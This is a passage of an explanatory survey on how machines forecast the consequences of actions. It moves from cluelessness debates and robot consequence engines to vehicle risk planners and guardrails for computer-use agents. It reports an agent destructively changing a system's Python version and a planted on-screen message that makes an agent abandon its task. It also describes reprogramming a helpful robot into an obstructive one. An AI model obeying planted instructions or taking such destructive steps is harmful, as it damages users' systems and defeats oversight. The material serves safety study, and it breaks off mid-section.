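A machine that can't compute all of this can merge parties into groups, whose members it must then treat alike, and stop simulating after H steps. Breadth, *b*, is the number of groups plus the number of links between them. The paper also uses "breadth" for the range of beings that someone cares about. But in the formal model every party belongs to some group, so *b* measures how finely the machine tells parties apart. Someone has to decide who is in the graph before the model can be applied.

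The cost of an evaluation is

Cost = αb + βbH^p

Here α is the cost of representing each group or link, β sets the cost of simulating it, and *p*, which is at least 1, sets how steeply that cost rises with the horizon. If the budget is B, the longest horizon the machine can afford is

H = (B/(βb) − α/β)^(1/p)

More breadth means a shorter horizon. When the budget is large compared with αb, doubling *b* halves the longest horizon if *p* is 1 and reduces it to 71 percent if *p* is 2.

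This follows by algebra from the formula for resource use, which Kanwal and colleagues chose because it is easy to work with. They didn't measure the resource use of a running system. The formula also leaves out most of the work of comparing plans, and the number of plans can grow exponentially with the horizon.

### The connector

The worked example is a small social network with two extremists, two moderates and a "connector" who is linked to all four. The extremists are also linked to each other, as are the moderates. Polarization starts at 1 for the extremists, 0.6 for the connector and 0 for the moderates. A planner decides once, at the start, whom to sanction. A sanction immediately lowers a user's polarization to 0.2 and reduces their influence to a tenth. But it also causes resentment, which raises their polarization at every later step and fades by only 5 percent a step. Welfare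 is at most 0 and falls as polarization and disagreement between linked users increase. The discount factor is 0.9.

| Horizon | Sanction nobody | Sanction the extremists | Sanction the extremists and the connector |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | −0.765 | −0.297 | −0.088 |
| 10 | −1.304 | −0.581 | −0.715 |
| Unlimited | −1.348 | −0.634 | −0.955 |

With a horizon of 2, the planner sanctions the connector too, but with a horizon of 10 it doesn't. Over an unlimited horizon, the short-sighted choice loses about 0.32. Kanwal and colleagues explain that sanctioning the connector quickly stops polarization from spilling over to the moderates, while the resentment it causes spreads slowly. Running their equations for the horizons in between shows that the planner's preference changes between 6 and 7 steps. By then, much of the damage is to the extremists. Their polarization is 0.57 if the planner also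 sanctioned the connector and 0.31 if it didn't, because a sanctioned connector no longer draws them toward the moderates.

Merging parties can cause the same loss. If the planner merges the two extremists into one group and the two moderates into another, but keeps the connector separate, it can still choose the best of the three options, which is to sanction only the extremists. If it groups the connector with the extremists, it has to treat all three alike, so it can no longer choose that option and loses 0.32 however far ahead it looks.

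The cost formula shows how the two mistakes compete. Suppose that α, β and *p* are all 1, the budget is 77 (an invented figure), and the planner considers only the three options above:

| Grouping | Breadth | Longest horizon | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Five separate users | 11 | 6 | Sanctions the connector too |
| Extremists, connector, moderates | 5 | 14 | Sanctions only the extremists |
| Extremists with connector, moderates | 3 | 24 | Sanctions the connector too |

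The most detailed planner stops one step too early. The planner that looks furthest ahead can't pick the option it needs, because it has merged that option with others. The middle grouping works because it treats the two extremists as the same, which is harmless here, and keeps a distinction that does matter. But to choose that grouping, a designer would have to know in advance which differences matter.

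All three planners have the same values, so the example also shows that machines can agree about what is good and still disagree about what to do. Kanwal and colleagues suggest that some disputes between ethical theories are like this. On their account, utilitarians put their effort into including many parties, while contractualists, who ask whether each person could reasonably object, use it to follow the effects on a few. They call these descriptions caricatures, and the example doesn't show that real moral disputes arise this way.

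Unlike a real planner, this one also has an exact model of how polarization spreads and how bad it is. Its forecasts stay as accurate as the full model's even after it merges users, whereas merging would normally make forecasts worse too. The "unlimited" horizon is also heavily discounted. With a discount factor of 0.9 per step, an effect 50 steps away keeps about 0.5 percent of its weight, so a backlash that took that long to build would hardly affect even the ideal choice. The five users and their numbers are invented, so the example shows that short horizons and coarse groups can reverse a decision, but not how often they do.

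### Lenman's argument

The short-sighted planner could have predicted the backlash by running its equations for a few more steps, but nobody has equations for most effects of real actions. In *Consequentialism and Cluelessness* (2000), the philosopher James Lenman argues that this ignorance is fatal to consequentialism.

His example, which Shiller quotes in *Chance and the dissipation of our acts' effects*, takes place in what is now southern Germany, a hundred years before the birth of Jesus. A bandit called Richard raids a village and, on a whim, spares a pregnant woman called Angie. She turns out to be an ancestor of Adolf Hitler. If results are what matter, perhaps Richard should not have spared her, but he could not have known this.

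Sparing Angie was identity-affecting, which means that it changed who would later exist. MIT OpenCourseWare's *Notes on Lenman, "Consequentialism and Cluelessness"* (2009) set out the argument in steps, which run roughly as follows:

1. Actions that change who will exist, and actions that lead to such actions, usually have enormous effects that nobody can trace.
2. Many of the most important actions are of this kind, and so are a very large number of trivial ones.
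3. The effects we can foresee are therefore a tiny part of the total.
4. According to consequentialism, the right action is the one with the best actual results.
5. So if consequentialism is true, we can almost never tell whether we are acting rightly.
6. Starting the Holocaust changed who would later exist, so we could not tell whether Hitler acted wrongly.
7. But we can tell. Consequentialism is therefore false.

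Trivial actions enter at step 2 because who is conceived depends on timing. In *Cluelessness*, Greaves imagines someone who stops to help an old lady across the road. This delays both of them, and then other people, by a few seconds. Some of those people will conceive a child that day, and a delay of seconds will almost certainly change which sperm fertilizes the egg. Everything that child does is then partly a result of helping the old lady.

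The obvious reply is to reject step 4 in favour of expected results, which are all a machine can use anyway. According to the MIT notes, Lenman answers that the only reason to follow expected value would be that doing so actually produces the best results, and we can't know that it does. Richard Yetter Chappell disagrees in an essay also called *Consequentialism and Cluelessness*, arguing that maximizing expected value is the best use of the information someone has. If they could identify a better policy, it would have the higher expected value, and they would already be following it.

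### Do the unknown effects cancel out?

Greaves points out that the good and bad among so many unknown effects almost certainly won't balance. Suppose, using invented numbers, that helping the old lady is worth 1 and has 10,000 unknown effects, each equally likely to be worth +1 or −1 and independent of the rest. Their total is a random walk, whose typical size grows with the square root of the number of steps. Here it averages about 80 in one direction or the other, so the chance that helping turns out better overall than walking on is only 50.4 percent.

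The unknown effects do cancel in expectation, because each is as likely to be good as bad, so the expected value of helping is still higher by exactly 1. More generally, for any story in which helping the old lady leads to a dictator in the 22nd century, there is an equally plausible story in which walking past her does. Greaves calls this simple cluelessness and concludes that it does not threaten decisions based on expected value.

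This reasoning relies on a principle of indifference, by which we should give possibilities equal probability when we have no more reason to believe one than another. Lenman rejects the principle, and it does lead to contradictions if applied everywhere. If you know only that someone will take a book with a single-coloured cover from a shelf, red gets a probability of one half when the options are "red" and "not red", but one tenth when the options are ten colours. Greaves replies that this rules out only the unrestricted principle. Someone who knows nothing about a coin should still give heads a probability of one half, and doctors who interpret medical trials rely on similar assumptions. She admits that nobody has worked out exactly which restricted version is correct.

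Chappell thinks even this concedes too much. The person helping doesn't need a principle, because nobody has given them a reason to think helping is riskier than not helping. He also rejects the idea that a known benefit becomes trivial beside enormous unknown ones, because saving a life is worth one life whatever else is at stake.

Chappell imagines a box that will either cause or prevent a future holocaust if you open it. If both are equally likely, opening it has an expected value of zero, the same as opening an empty box, but only the first box gives you a strong reason to find out more before deciding. A machine that records only the expected value cannot tell the two cases apart.

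Whether unknown effects are symmetric is still disputed. In *Cluelessness* (2026), Anthony DiGiovanni argues that discovering a possible consequence we had missed should change our beliefs about the ones we are still missing, which breaks the symmetry. A commenter replies that if the discovery shows which way our estimates are biased, we should correct them, and then we are no longer clueless. The reply works when the direction is clear, but a discovery might show that an estimate is unreliable without showing which way to correct it. The EA Forum's *Cluelessness Critiques Week* gathered further responses to DiGiovanni's argument in August 2026.

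### Do effects fade?

An older reply is that the effects of an action die away like ripples on a pond, as the philosopher J. J. C. Smart put it in 1973. Greaves thinks this is refuted by actions that change which people come to exist. The number of people whose existence depends on a delay of a few seconds grows with each generation.

Shiller defends a version of the idea that depends on chance. If many events could truly have gone either way, an action leaves open a vast range of futures. Shiller compares the futures left open by two actions to two very large random samples from the same population, which will have nearly the same mix of wars, democracies and so on. Putting the three of diamonds on top of a deck before a fair shuffle doesn't change the chance of drawing it afterwards. Similarly, sparing Angie made it possible for Hitler to be born, but it may have barely changed the chance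 that some genocidal dictator would arise in the 20th century.

In another of his examples, one coin lands heads 98 percent of the time and another lands tails 98 percent of the time. Someone tosses one of them repeatedly, switching to the other coin whenever a toss goes against the current coin's bias. The hundredth toss matches the first coin's bias only about 51 percent of the time, so the choice of starting coin, which strongly affects the first toss, has almost no effect on the last.

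Shiller's argument covers only routine actions, and it assumes that the laws of nature leave room for chance. Without chance, each action leads to exactly one future, so there is no range of futures to compare. An action that starts a lasting trend or does something irreversible isn't routine, because it changes the odds of later events as well as the first. A small change in probability may also matter if enough is at stake. If the future holds a quintillion (10¹⁸) lives, raising the chance that they all go well by 10⁻¹⁷ is worth ten lives in expectation. Shiller's argument is a reason to think that a routine action shifts this chance very little, but it includes no estimate to compare with 10⁻¹⁷.

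### When there are reasons on both sides

Neither cancelling nor fading helps with what Greaves calls complex cluelessness, where we have reasons to think that one action's indirect effects will tend to be much better than another's, reasons to think the opposite, and no clear way to weigh these reasons against each other.

Her main example is the Against Malaria Foundation, which gives out insecticide-treated bednets. Charity evaluators rank it highly because it prevents deaths among children under five. Preventing those deaths also changes the size of the population for decades, because the children may have children of their own and because lower child mortality affects how many children other parents have. There are serious arguments both that a larger population would be good and that it would be bad, and the effect of the population change could be larger than the direct benefit. Unlike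 the stories about the dictator, these arguments are not symmetrical, so indifference gives no reason to treat them as equal.

Kollin and colleagues put invented numbers on a similar case. A donor can pay for bednets, worth 10 to a child, or grant a sick child's wish, worth 1. The value for future generations is −100 if resources run out and 50 if they don't. If the donor pays for the wish, the chance of depletion is 0.3, and the total expected value is 1 + 0.3 × (−100) + 0.7 × 50 = 6. If the donor pays for bednets, the evidence shows only that the chance is between 0.3 and 0.8, so the total is between −60 and 15. Bednets are better only if the chance is below 0.36, so the donor can't tell which option is better, even though bednets give a child ten times the benefit. Greaves also represents such uncertainty with a set of probabilities instead of a single one.

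Complex cluelessness also arises outside charity and the distant future. Greaves finds it in decisions about going to war, raising taxes or taking a job. The care robot might face it within a month. Steadying patients could make them weaker because they walk less by themselves, or stronger because they feel safe enough to walk more. A trial on the ward could settle which effect is larger, but no trial could show how population growth will affect the next thousand years.

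Greaves is unsure how serious the problem is, since most people settle everyday cases by judgment and don't feel paralysed. *The Cluelessness Objection Revisited* rejects her distinction between simple and complex cases and argues that cluelessness is a bigger problem than she believes.

### Counting only what can be foreseen

In cases of simple cluelessness, Greaves's argument implies that only foreseeable effects bear on a choice. She counts an effect as foreseeable if we have clear reason to think it more likely after one action than another, even if it is distant or improbable. A fixed horizon is therefore a crude way to apply the idea, because it can exclude foreseeable effects. With a horizon of 2, the moderation planner left out a backlash that its own equations predicted.

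Kollin and colleagues extend the idea to complex cases with an approach they call bracketing. In its simpler form, the donor sets aside everyone for whom it is unclear which action is better, and decides based on the rest. This excludes future generations, which leaves bednets ahead by 10 to 1.

This can go badly wrong when the uncertain effects on different people are connected. Suppose that a machine is thinking of changing a schedule, and either of two situations may hold. The machine knows only that the chance of the first is between 0.3 and 0.7. (The numbers are invented.) The table shows how much each person gains or loses from the change:

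| | First situation | Second situation |
|---|---|---|
| Ann | +1 | +1 |
| Ben | +10 | −12 |
| Cara | −12 | +10 |
| Total | −1 | −1 |

It is unclear whether the change is good for Ben, and also unclear whether it is good for Cara, so the machine sets both aside. Ann gains, so the machine makes the change, although this lowers the total in both situations. Kollin and colleagues prefer another version, in which the machine looks for the largest groups for which the verdict is clear. Here the change is clearly worse for all three people taken together, so the machine keeps the old schedule.

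Both versions can still produce rankings that go in a circle, like the three tuberculosis treatments compared by counterfactual harm. A machine with such a ranking might accept a series of trades that each look like an improvement and end up worse off than it began. Kollin and colleagues propose a rule for sequences of choices that avoids this. They also accept that bracketing favours helping people in the near future, since effects on the distant future are most likely to drop out. But bracketing differs from discounting. If a donor is more confident about an effect in fifty years than about one next year, bracketing would keep the later effect and drop the earlier one.

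## How does a robot test an action before taking it?

When a robot moves among people, many foreseeable effects of its actions, such as a collision or a fall, are only seconds away. The robot can forecast them by copying the situation it senses into a simulator, running each action it could take, and comparing the results before it moves. *Simulation-Based Internal Models for Safer Robots* (2018) traces the idea to the psychologist Kenneth Craik, who wrote in 1943 that an organism with a "small-scale model" of the world in its head could try out actions before committing to one.

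In 2014, roboticists in Bristol used such a simulation to protect others as well as the robot. One of them, Alan Winfield, explains in Robohub's *How ethical is your ethical robot* that judging actions by their results is more practical because a simulator can estimate those results, whereas it is much harder to see how to build a robot that follows duties or has virtues.

### The consequence engine

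Winfield, Blum and Liu (2014), in *Towards an Ethical Robot*, call their system a consequence engine. It repeats the following cycle:

1. A tracking system supplies the positions and headings of the robot and everyone near it, and the engine sets up the simulator to match.
2. The simulator runs one candidate action for a fixed time, moving the other people as well as the robot.
3. An evaluator scores the danger to each of them, from 0 (safe) to 10 (very dangerous).
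4. After the engine has done this for every candidate, a set of rules called the safety/ethical logic compares the scores, and the engine passes the weighted actions to the part of the robot's controller that selects one.

The controller also works without the engine. In *On internal models, consequence engines and Popperian creatures* (Robohub, 2014), Winfield describes the engine as a governor that blocks bad actions but does not drive the robot.

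In the main example, a robot and a human are both heading for a hole in the ground. The robot can block the human's path by moving ahead and to the right.

| Robot's action | Danger to robot | Danger to human | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ahead left | 0 | 10 | Robot is safe, human falls |
| Ahead | 10 | 10 | Both fall |
| Ahead right | 4 | 4 | They collide at low speed |
| Stand still | 0 | 10 | Robot is safe, human falls |

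If the human is equally safe whatever the robot does, the robot picks an action that is safe for itself. Otherwise, it picks the action least dangerous for the human. In this case, it moves ahead right and collides with the human.

Adding up each row leads to the same choice, ahead right, which has the lowest total, 8. But if the collision were worse for the robot, at 7 instead of 4, the total would be 11, and a machine that minimized the total would let the human fall. Under Winfield and colleagues' rule, the robot would still choose the collision, because its own danger doesn't count whenever it can make the human safer.

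The table contains no probabilities because the simulator, like Wyner and colleagues' model, produces only one future for each action.

### Tests with small robots

Winfield and colleagues tested the engine on e-pucks, which are small wheeled robots, in an arena of 2.2 by 1.8 metres. The hole was a virtual square 60 centimetres across, and only robot A, which had the consequence engine, received its position. A second robot, H, stood in for the human. H drove straight ahead and turned away only when its infrared sensors detected an obstacle, so A could keep it out of the hole by getting in its way.

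The simulator ran on a laptop at about 600 times real speed. The engine started a new cycle every half second, so each cycle could simulate about 300 seconds, enough to follow about 30 actions for 10 seconds each. A could travel at most a metre in 10 seconds. Looking 20 seconds ahead would have left time for only about 15 actions, a trade-off much like the one between detail and horizon in the moderation example.

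Each action was a drive to one of 30 points spread over a square metre around the hole and A's goal. With so many actions, the experimenters replaced the simple table with a formula that favoured points near the goal and penalized those that led into the hole. When the simulation showed another robot in danger, the formula also favoured points near that robot, and gave this more weight than closeness to the goal.

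In every run, A steered around the hole when it was alone, and when H headed for the hole, A drove over to deflect it and then continued to its own goal. Winfield and colleagues don't say how many runs there were.

They then added a second stand-in, H2, which started at the same distance from the hole as H. In a blog post also titled *Towards an Ethical Robot*, Winfield (2014) reports that A saved both robots in 3 of 33 runs, one robot in 16 runs, and neither in 14.

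Winfield writes that A clearly had time to save one robot even in the runs where it saved neither. The videos showed that it sometimes started toward one robot and then turned toward the other until it was too late to reach either. The engine made a new decision every half second, with no memory of the last one. Because both robots were in about equal danger, small differences in their positions could reverse the decision. A's forecasts of the danger were correct, but it still failed to prevent the falls. It saved 22 of the 66 robots. If A had chosen one robot at random in each run and stayed with that choice, it should have saved at least 33.

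Winfield had deliberately left out a rule for choosing between the two people, partly because he thought ethicists rather than engineers should write it. A reader of his blog pointed out that Isaac Asimov's fictional robots settle exact ties at random and then stick to the result. But Winfield, Blum and Liu (2015), in *Ethics for Autonomous Robots*, describe always sticking to the first decision as "just as bad". A robot that never reconsiders would keep chasing the first person even after she had turned away from the hole by herself.

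### A crowded corridor

*Simulation-Based Internal Models for Safer Robots* describes a test of the engine in a busier place, where one e-puck had to travel along a corridor 2.2 metres long and 1 metre wide while five others moved around in it. The engine counted an action as dangerous if it would bring the robot within 22 centimetres of any of the others. The experimenters ran 54 trials with the engine and 54 from the same starting positions with only infrared obstacle avoidance.

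| Average per run | Avoidance only | Consequence engine |
|---|---|---|
| Share of time in danger | 25.2% | 2.0% |
| Distance travelled | 1.93 m | 2.65 m |
| Time taken | 19.6 s | 31.6 s |

The robot was in danger far less often, but it took 61 percent longer to reach the other end.

The engine simulated each action between 7.5 and 15 seconds ahead. It lengthened an action's horizon after a safe forecast and shortened it after a dangerous one. A much longer horizon would have been worse even with unlimited computing power, because simulation errors grow over time and almost any action eventually leads to some danger. With every action leading to danger, the robot would find no safe one and might not move at all. The experimenters suggest that giving later dangers less weight could prevent this.

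### The same forecasts with different aims

Vanderelst and Winfield (2017), in *An architecture for ethical robots inspired by the simulation theory of cognition*, applied the idea to the NAO, a humanoid robot about 60 centimetres tall. They knew of only two earlier projects that had put ethical principles into physical robots, one of which was the e-puck work. They programmed one NAO to follow Asimov's three laws of robotics, which put human safety first, obedience second and the robot's own safety third, while a second NAO stood in for the human.

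The arena contained two target positions, one of which was dangerous. The robot used the direction of the human's gaze to infer where she was going. It then considered up to five places to go: the two targets and three points along her predicted path. It dropped any that it couldn't reach before her. The simulator moved both of them in straight lines and stopped them if they came within half a metre of each other.

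The robot scored safety from 0 to 1, with higher scores further from the dangerous target. If the human's predicted safety was above 0.75, meaning she would end up more than about 36 centimetres from the target, the robot considered both its orders and its own safety, giving more weight to its orders. Otherwise, it considered only her safety.

The robot behaved as intended in all four experiments. When it had no orders, it avoided the dangerous target, but it went there when the human told it to. When she walked toward the danger, it intercepted her, although this brought it closer to the danger than she was. It did this even when she had ordered it to go elsewhere, and then carried out the order.

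To prevent needless switching, the ethical layer imposed its best option only if that option scored at least 0.2 higher than the next best. Each experiment had only one human. With two people in equal danger, the best options might score almost the same, and the layer would then impose neither.

In *The Dark Side of Ethical Robots*, Vanderelst and Winfield (2018) later had the same kind of robot play a version of the shell game with a human. There were two buttons, and only the robot knew which one won a reward. The robot could do nothing, walk to either button or point to either button. For each of these five actions, it predicted which button it and the human would each reach, assuming that she would always go where it pointed.

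The original robot pointed to the winning button whenever the human was heading for the other one. The experimenters then changed the single line of code that scored the outcomes, and the robot walked to the winning button itself, sometimes blocking the human's way. After another change to the same line, it pointed to the other button when she headed for the winning one, and did nothing when she was already making a mistake. A programmer can turn the helpful robot into this aggressive one just by reversing the sign of the human's score.

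Vanderelst and Winfield conclude that the danger of tampering raises serious doubts about building ethical decision-making into safety-critical robots such as driverless cars. They consider encryption and checks against a secure server, but think neither would stop the most determined hackers. Their experiment shows that the forecasts a robot needs to help someone can also be used to harm them. The experiment is weaker evidence against ethical scoring itself, since a car without it also has to predict where pedestrians will go. They reply that a car without ethical scoring is harder to turn into a weapon, because an explicitly ethical robot's behaviour depends on a few rules that an attacker can change.

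### What the proof covers

Putting the ethics in a few rules also makes them easier to check. Dennis, Fisher and Winfield (2015), in *Towards Verifiably Ethical Robot Behaviour*, used model checking, in which one program explores every possible run of another to check whether a property always holds. They rewrote the consequence engine in Java and gave it four abstract actions. Each action could lead to any combination of four outcomes: a fall into the hole or a collision, for either the human or the robot. This gives 2¹⁶ = 65,536 cases. In every case, the engine chose an action that it predicted would put the human in the hole only when it predicted the same for all the other actions. It also followed its other priorities correctly.

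They also checked a complete robot on a grid of five by five squares with a hole in the middle. At each step, two humans each had a 50 percent chance of moving toward the hole. The robot always reached its goal. If it believed a human was in danger and it had a safe path to them, that human never fell. But one of the two still fell with a probability of about 0.72. The robot always first moved to the corner closest to its goal, which put the hole between it and that human.

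These proofs show that the engine handles its forecasts correctly, but Dennis and colleagues assume that the simulator's forecasts are reliable and that someone has already ranked the outcomes. The simulation also covers only one action by the robot, so the engine can't detect that moving to the corner now will prevent a rescue later. The proofs apply to the Java version, but the e-pucks used a different scoring method.

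### Sharing out risk on the road

A car can't avoid every path with some chance of a collision, because then it would hardly move. Geisslinger, Poszler and Lienkamp (2022), in *An Ethical Trajectory Planning Algorithm for Autonomous Vehicles*, therefore work with probabilities. Their planner generates many candidate paths and, for each path and each road user, calculates

risk = p × H

Here *p* is the probability of a collision and H is the expected harm from it, on a scale from 0 (no injury) to 1 (the greatest possible harm). The risk changes along the path, and the planner uses its highest value.

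A neural network predicts each road user's most likely path and how far they might stray from it. The planner uses these predictions to calculate *p*, the chance that the car and that road user will overlap.

To find H, Geisslinger and colleagues fitted a statistical model to US crash records. It uses the angle and place of impact, whether the person has a vehicle around them, and how much the collision changes their speed:

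Δv_A = m_B / (m_A + m_B) × relative speed

A and B are the two parties and *m* is mass. If a 1,500-kilogram car hits a cyclist who weighs 100 kilograms with her bicycle, at a relative speed of 8 metres per second, her speed changes by 7.5 metres per second and the car's by only 0.5, so the collision is much more dangerous for her. The model does not include damage to property or personal characteristics such as age.

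The planner rejects paths that exceed a maximum acceptable risk, unless there is no alternative. It compares the rest on comfort, progress and risk. The risk score combines the average risk to everyone, the differences between people's risks, and the worst harm anyone could suffer, however unlikely. This last part is a form of maximin. The score also gives less weight to the risk to people responsible for the danger, for example because they broke a traffic rule.

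The following example shows why the differences matter. A car can pass a cyclist closely or move further into the oncoming lane. The risks are per 10,000, and the worst possible injury is the same either way. (The numbers are invented.)

| Path | Cyclist | Car's passenger | Oncoming driver | Total risk | Sum of differences |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pass closely | 100 | 4 | 0 | 104 | 200 |
| Pass widely | 30 | 40 | 40 | 110 | 20 |

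A planner that protects only its passenger passes closely, and so does one that minimizes total risk. A planner that gives equal weight to total risk and to the differences in risk between people passes widely. Equality wouldn't work as the only rule, because a path on which all three people faced a risk of 40 would then rank above passing widely, even though that path is worse for the cyclist and no better for anyone else.

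Geisslinger and colleagues tested their ethical planner in 2,000 simulated traffic scenarios, some recorded on real roads and others designed to be dangerous. They compared it with a selfish planner, which minimized only its own car's risk, and a standard planner that ignored risk. Since most of the risks were close to zero, they looked at the 100 highest for each group of road users. The car's own risk was similar under the ethical and selfish planners, but the ethical planner exposed other road users, especially pedestrians and cyclists, to much less risk.

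The planner uses the same model to choose its path as to estimate these risks, so some reduction is expected by design. The harm in simulated crashes is a better test, and by that measure the ethical planner harmed other road users about as much as the selfish one. Geisslinger and colleagues attribute the discrepancy to inaccuracies in the risk model and the small number of accidents. They weighted all the principles equally and leave it to society to choose the real weights. They didn't test the rule about responsibility, because the other road users followed fixed paths and couldn't respond to the car.

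### Risk from the other driver's side

Tolksdorf, Tejada and colleagues (2026), in *Considering Perspectives for Automated Driving Ethics*, question whose knowledge these probabilities should reflect. They object that Geisslinger and colleagues' planner estimates risk only from the car's point of view. If a car overtakes through another driver's blind spot, its planner estimates the risk using the car's intended path, which the other driver doesn't know.

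Their own planner calculates two risks for each pair. One is the risk to the car, given what it can predict about the other vehicle. The other is the risk to the other vehicle, given how well its driver could predict the car. The planner can minimize the car's risk, the other road users' risk, or the average of the two.

They ran 683 simulated scenarios of junctions, merging lanes and highways. Minimizing the average risk lowered the risk to each of the other road users by 8.4 to 22.3 percent and raised the car's risk by 7.5 to 8.7 percent, compared with minimizing only the car's risk. Minimizing only the other road users' risk gave the worst overall result, because it put the car in much more danger without consistently making anyone else much safer.

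In one merging scenario, the planner accelerated into a narrow gap when other drivers could predict the car's movements well, and slowed down to wait for a larger gap when they couldn't.

Tolksdorf and colleagues set the other drivers' uncertainty by hand to low, moderate or high, because methods for estimating it are still at an early stage. As in the 2022 tests, the other vehicles moved without reacting to the car. The newer planner takes account of what other drivers might expect, but the tests therefore don't show how those drivers would respond.

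### What the simulator leaves out

In all these experiments with physical robots, an external tracking system supplied everyone's position, and the experimenters defined what counted as dangerous. In the corridor, the tracking system's coordinates were rotated by about 3 degrees, which the experimenters think caused most of the growing gap between predicted and actual paths. Over a metre, that rotation shifts a position by about 5 centimetres, almost a quarter of the safety distance. Forecasting again every half second doesn't correct the error, because the new positions are rotated by the same amount.

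When the experimenters repeated the corridor test entirely in simulation, the robot with the engine was in danger 0.3 percent of the time, compared with 2.0 percent for the real robot. A hospital robot that relied on its own cameras would face larger errors. It might also miss someone, in which case the simulator would show an empty corridor.

Predicting people is harder than predicting the robots that stood in for them. In the corridor, the simulator ran exactly the same code as the other robots, so it contained the rules they followed. The e-puck rescues worked because H turned away from obstacles. A person who saw a robot driving at her might step around it and into the hole. People can also learn to exploit a machine's caution. Geisslinger and colleagues mention that pedestrians might step in front of a driverless car because they know it will stop. A simulation in which everyone else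 follows a fixed path can't show this, because the car's behaviour doesn't affect theirs.

A robot can also choose only from the actions it simulates, so if the best action isn't among them, more accurate forecasts won't lead the robot to it. The e-puck could block someone's path but couldn't shout a warning. Similarly, Bob complained that the car that steered him into a fence could have alerted him instead.

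Dennis and Fisher (2018), in *Practical Challenges in Explicit Ethical Machine Reasoning*, point out that ethics affects which actions a robot considers as well as how it scores them. The NAO's ordinary controller suggested points along the human's path, which are useful mainly to a robot that may need to stop her. They report that researchers in Bristol were working on an ethical layer that could request more options if the first ones weren't good enough. But each new option takes time to simulate, and a robot trying to prevent an accident may have only a fraction of a second.

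Dennis and Fisher add that simulation is a poor way to detect threats to someone's free will, or to privacy within a family. A simulator can predict that a robot will hand a man's medical letter to his daughter, but it can't tell from his predicted movements whether he wanted her to read it. In such cases, the robot may need to ask before it acts. In Dennis and Fisher's own example, a home robot checks that a smoker knows the risks and, if he does, lets him smoke.

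## How reliable are forecasts of an action's results in open-ended settings?

The e-puck's simulator could forecast a fall into the hole because its programmers knew how the robots moved. Nobody has equations for what happens after a software agent edits a system file or sends a client the wrong spreadsheet. Developers instead use large language models, which have learned from vast amounts of text which events tend to lead to which outcomes. Given a description of the situation and a proposed action, the model describes what would happen next. A language model used this way is a world model, meaning that it predicts the state an action will produce.

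### A guardrail that looks ahead

*SafePred* (Chen, Liao and colleagues, 2026) applies the idea to agents that operate a computer through its screen. SafePred is a guardrail, a program that checks an agent's actions before they take effect. In the paper's opening example, an agent gets a project running by changing the version of Python that the operating system uses. A check of the immediate result finds nothing wrong, but other system software depended on the old version, and the repair may require reinstalling the whole system.

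SafePred checks each action as follows:

1. The agent proposes an action. The language model receives it together with a text version of the screen, the task, the safety policies, the agent's plan and up to seven earlier steps.
2. The model describes how the screen will change. It then describes the longer-term effect, such as whether the action advances the task, blocks a later step or can't be undone.
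3. The model lists any policies that the action would violate, and the system gives the action a risk score.
4. If the score is below a threshold, the action goes ahead. Otherwise, the agent receives an explanation and a suggestion, and revises its action and its plan.

The long-term forecast is a single general description. Chen and colleagues avoided simulating one screen after another because errors build up and because an attacker could add something to the screen at any point.

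In one example, an agent has to indent some lines of code, but a message planted on the screen tells it to stop, and it proposes to give up. The model's first forecast is that nothing on the screen will change. The second adds that the task will never be finished, and the action gets a risk score of 0.8.

They tested SafePred on an agent built on GPT-4o, using two task sets, OS-Harm and WASP. The short-term risks were mostly planted instructions like the one above. The long-term risks included insecure code and passwords stored as plain text. The counts below are calculated from the percentages in the paper.

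| Risk | Tasks | Followed policies, no guardrail | Followed policies, SafePred | Completed, no guardrail | Completed, SafePred |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Long-term, OS-Harm | 44 | 41 | 44 | 10 | 11 |
| Short-term, OS-Harm | 56 | 46 | 55 | 12 | 24 |
| Short-term, WASP | 84 | 46 | 82 | 53 | 82 |

(The paper gives a completion rate of 35 percent for the long-term tasks, but that is the rate for all of OS-Harm, and the other figures imply 11 tasks out of 44.)

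SafePred helped a great deal with short-term risks. Long-term risks are the reason for looking ahead, but the evidence on them comes from only three tasks. A general safety prompt also brought policy compliance to 44 out of 44, but the agent then completed only one task. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that existing tests contain few delayed harms.

Lin, Yu and colleagues (2026), a rival team, got less favourable results in *DreamGuard* when they ran SafePred on recorded tasks in which risk builds up over several steps. SafePred raised an alarm in 37.0 percent of the unsafe runs and 44.4 percent of the safe ones, so an alarm was, if anything, a sign that a run was safe. On three other benchmarks, mainly about immediate hazards, it caught between 14.7 and 37.5 percent of unsafe runs.

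Lin and colleagues' own system predicts a compressed numerical state instead of a written description. It caught 96.3 percent of the unsafe runs in the first test and raised false alarms in 3.7 percent of the safe ones. But they had trained it on other runs from the same benchmark. On AgentDojo, a benchmark they had not used in training, it caught 76.9 percent of the unsafe runs and raised false alarms in 29.4 percent of the safe ones.

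### When harm is rare

These results include two figures for each system because a useless predictor can still have high accuracy. Suppose that 50 of an agent's 1,000 actions are risky. A predictor that always answers "safe" is 95 percent accurate but finds none of the risky actions.

A second predictor catches 40 of the 50 risky actions but raises false alarms on 95 of the 950 safe ones. It classifies 895 of the 1,000 actions correctly, so its accuracy is only 89.5 percent. Its recall, the share of real risks that it catches, is 80 percent. Its precision, the share of its alarms that are correct, is 40/135, or about 30 percent. If we give a missed risk a weight of 50 and a false alarm a weight of 1, the first predictor's mistakes total 2,500 and the second's total 595.

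In *Predictive Safety Guardrails Do Not Always Make LLM Agents Safer*, Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2026) tested seven language models as predictors and found high accuracy but poor recall. They used recorded runs from two environments, HarnessAudit (digital office work with rules about access to information) and IS-Bench (simulated household chores). Each model saw a run up to some point and the next proposed action, then had to predict whether that action or a later one would break a safety rule, and which rule. The forecasts reached up to six actions ahead in the digital tasks and three in the household ones.

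When forecasting beyond the first action, several models missed many more of the risks and identified the right rule less often, even where their accuracy held steady. However, Qwen-AgentWorld, a model designed to predict how agents' environments change, caught a fairly stable share of the risks when it forecast a later step directly, and some models' scores on household tasks recovered at later steps. Forecasting one step at a time was not consistently better than forecasting the later step directly.

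Some of these errors come from mispredicting what the agent will do, rather than the effects of its action. Suppose a model predicts that the agent will remove private names from a report before publishing it, but the recorded agent leaves them in. The model has missed a risk, though it may have been able to predict the effects of publishing the names. An agent that looks several steps ahead has the same problem when predicting its own later choices.

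### What agents do with a forecast

Zhao and colleagues also tested the effect of predictions while an agent works, using three setups. The agent had no predictor in the first and could consult one but ignore its predictions in the second. In the third, a guardrail blocked any proposed action it rated too risky, and the agent had to propose another. Each of four models served as the agent, normally with the same model as the predictor.

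For digital tasks, the table shows a score out of 100 for respecting limits on tools, data and information flow. For household tasks, it shows the percentage that the agent completed with safety confirmed.

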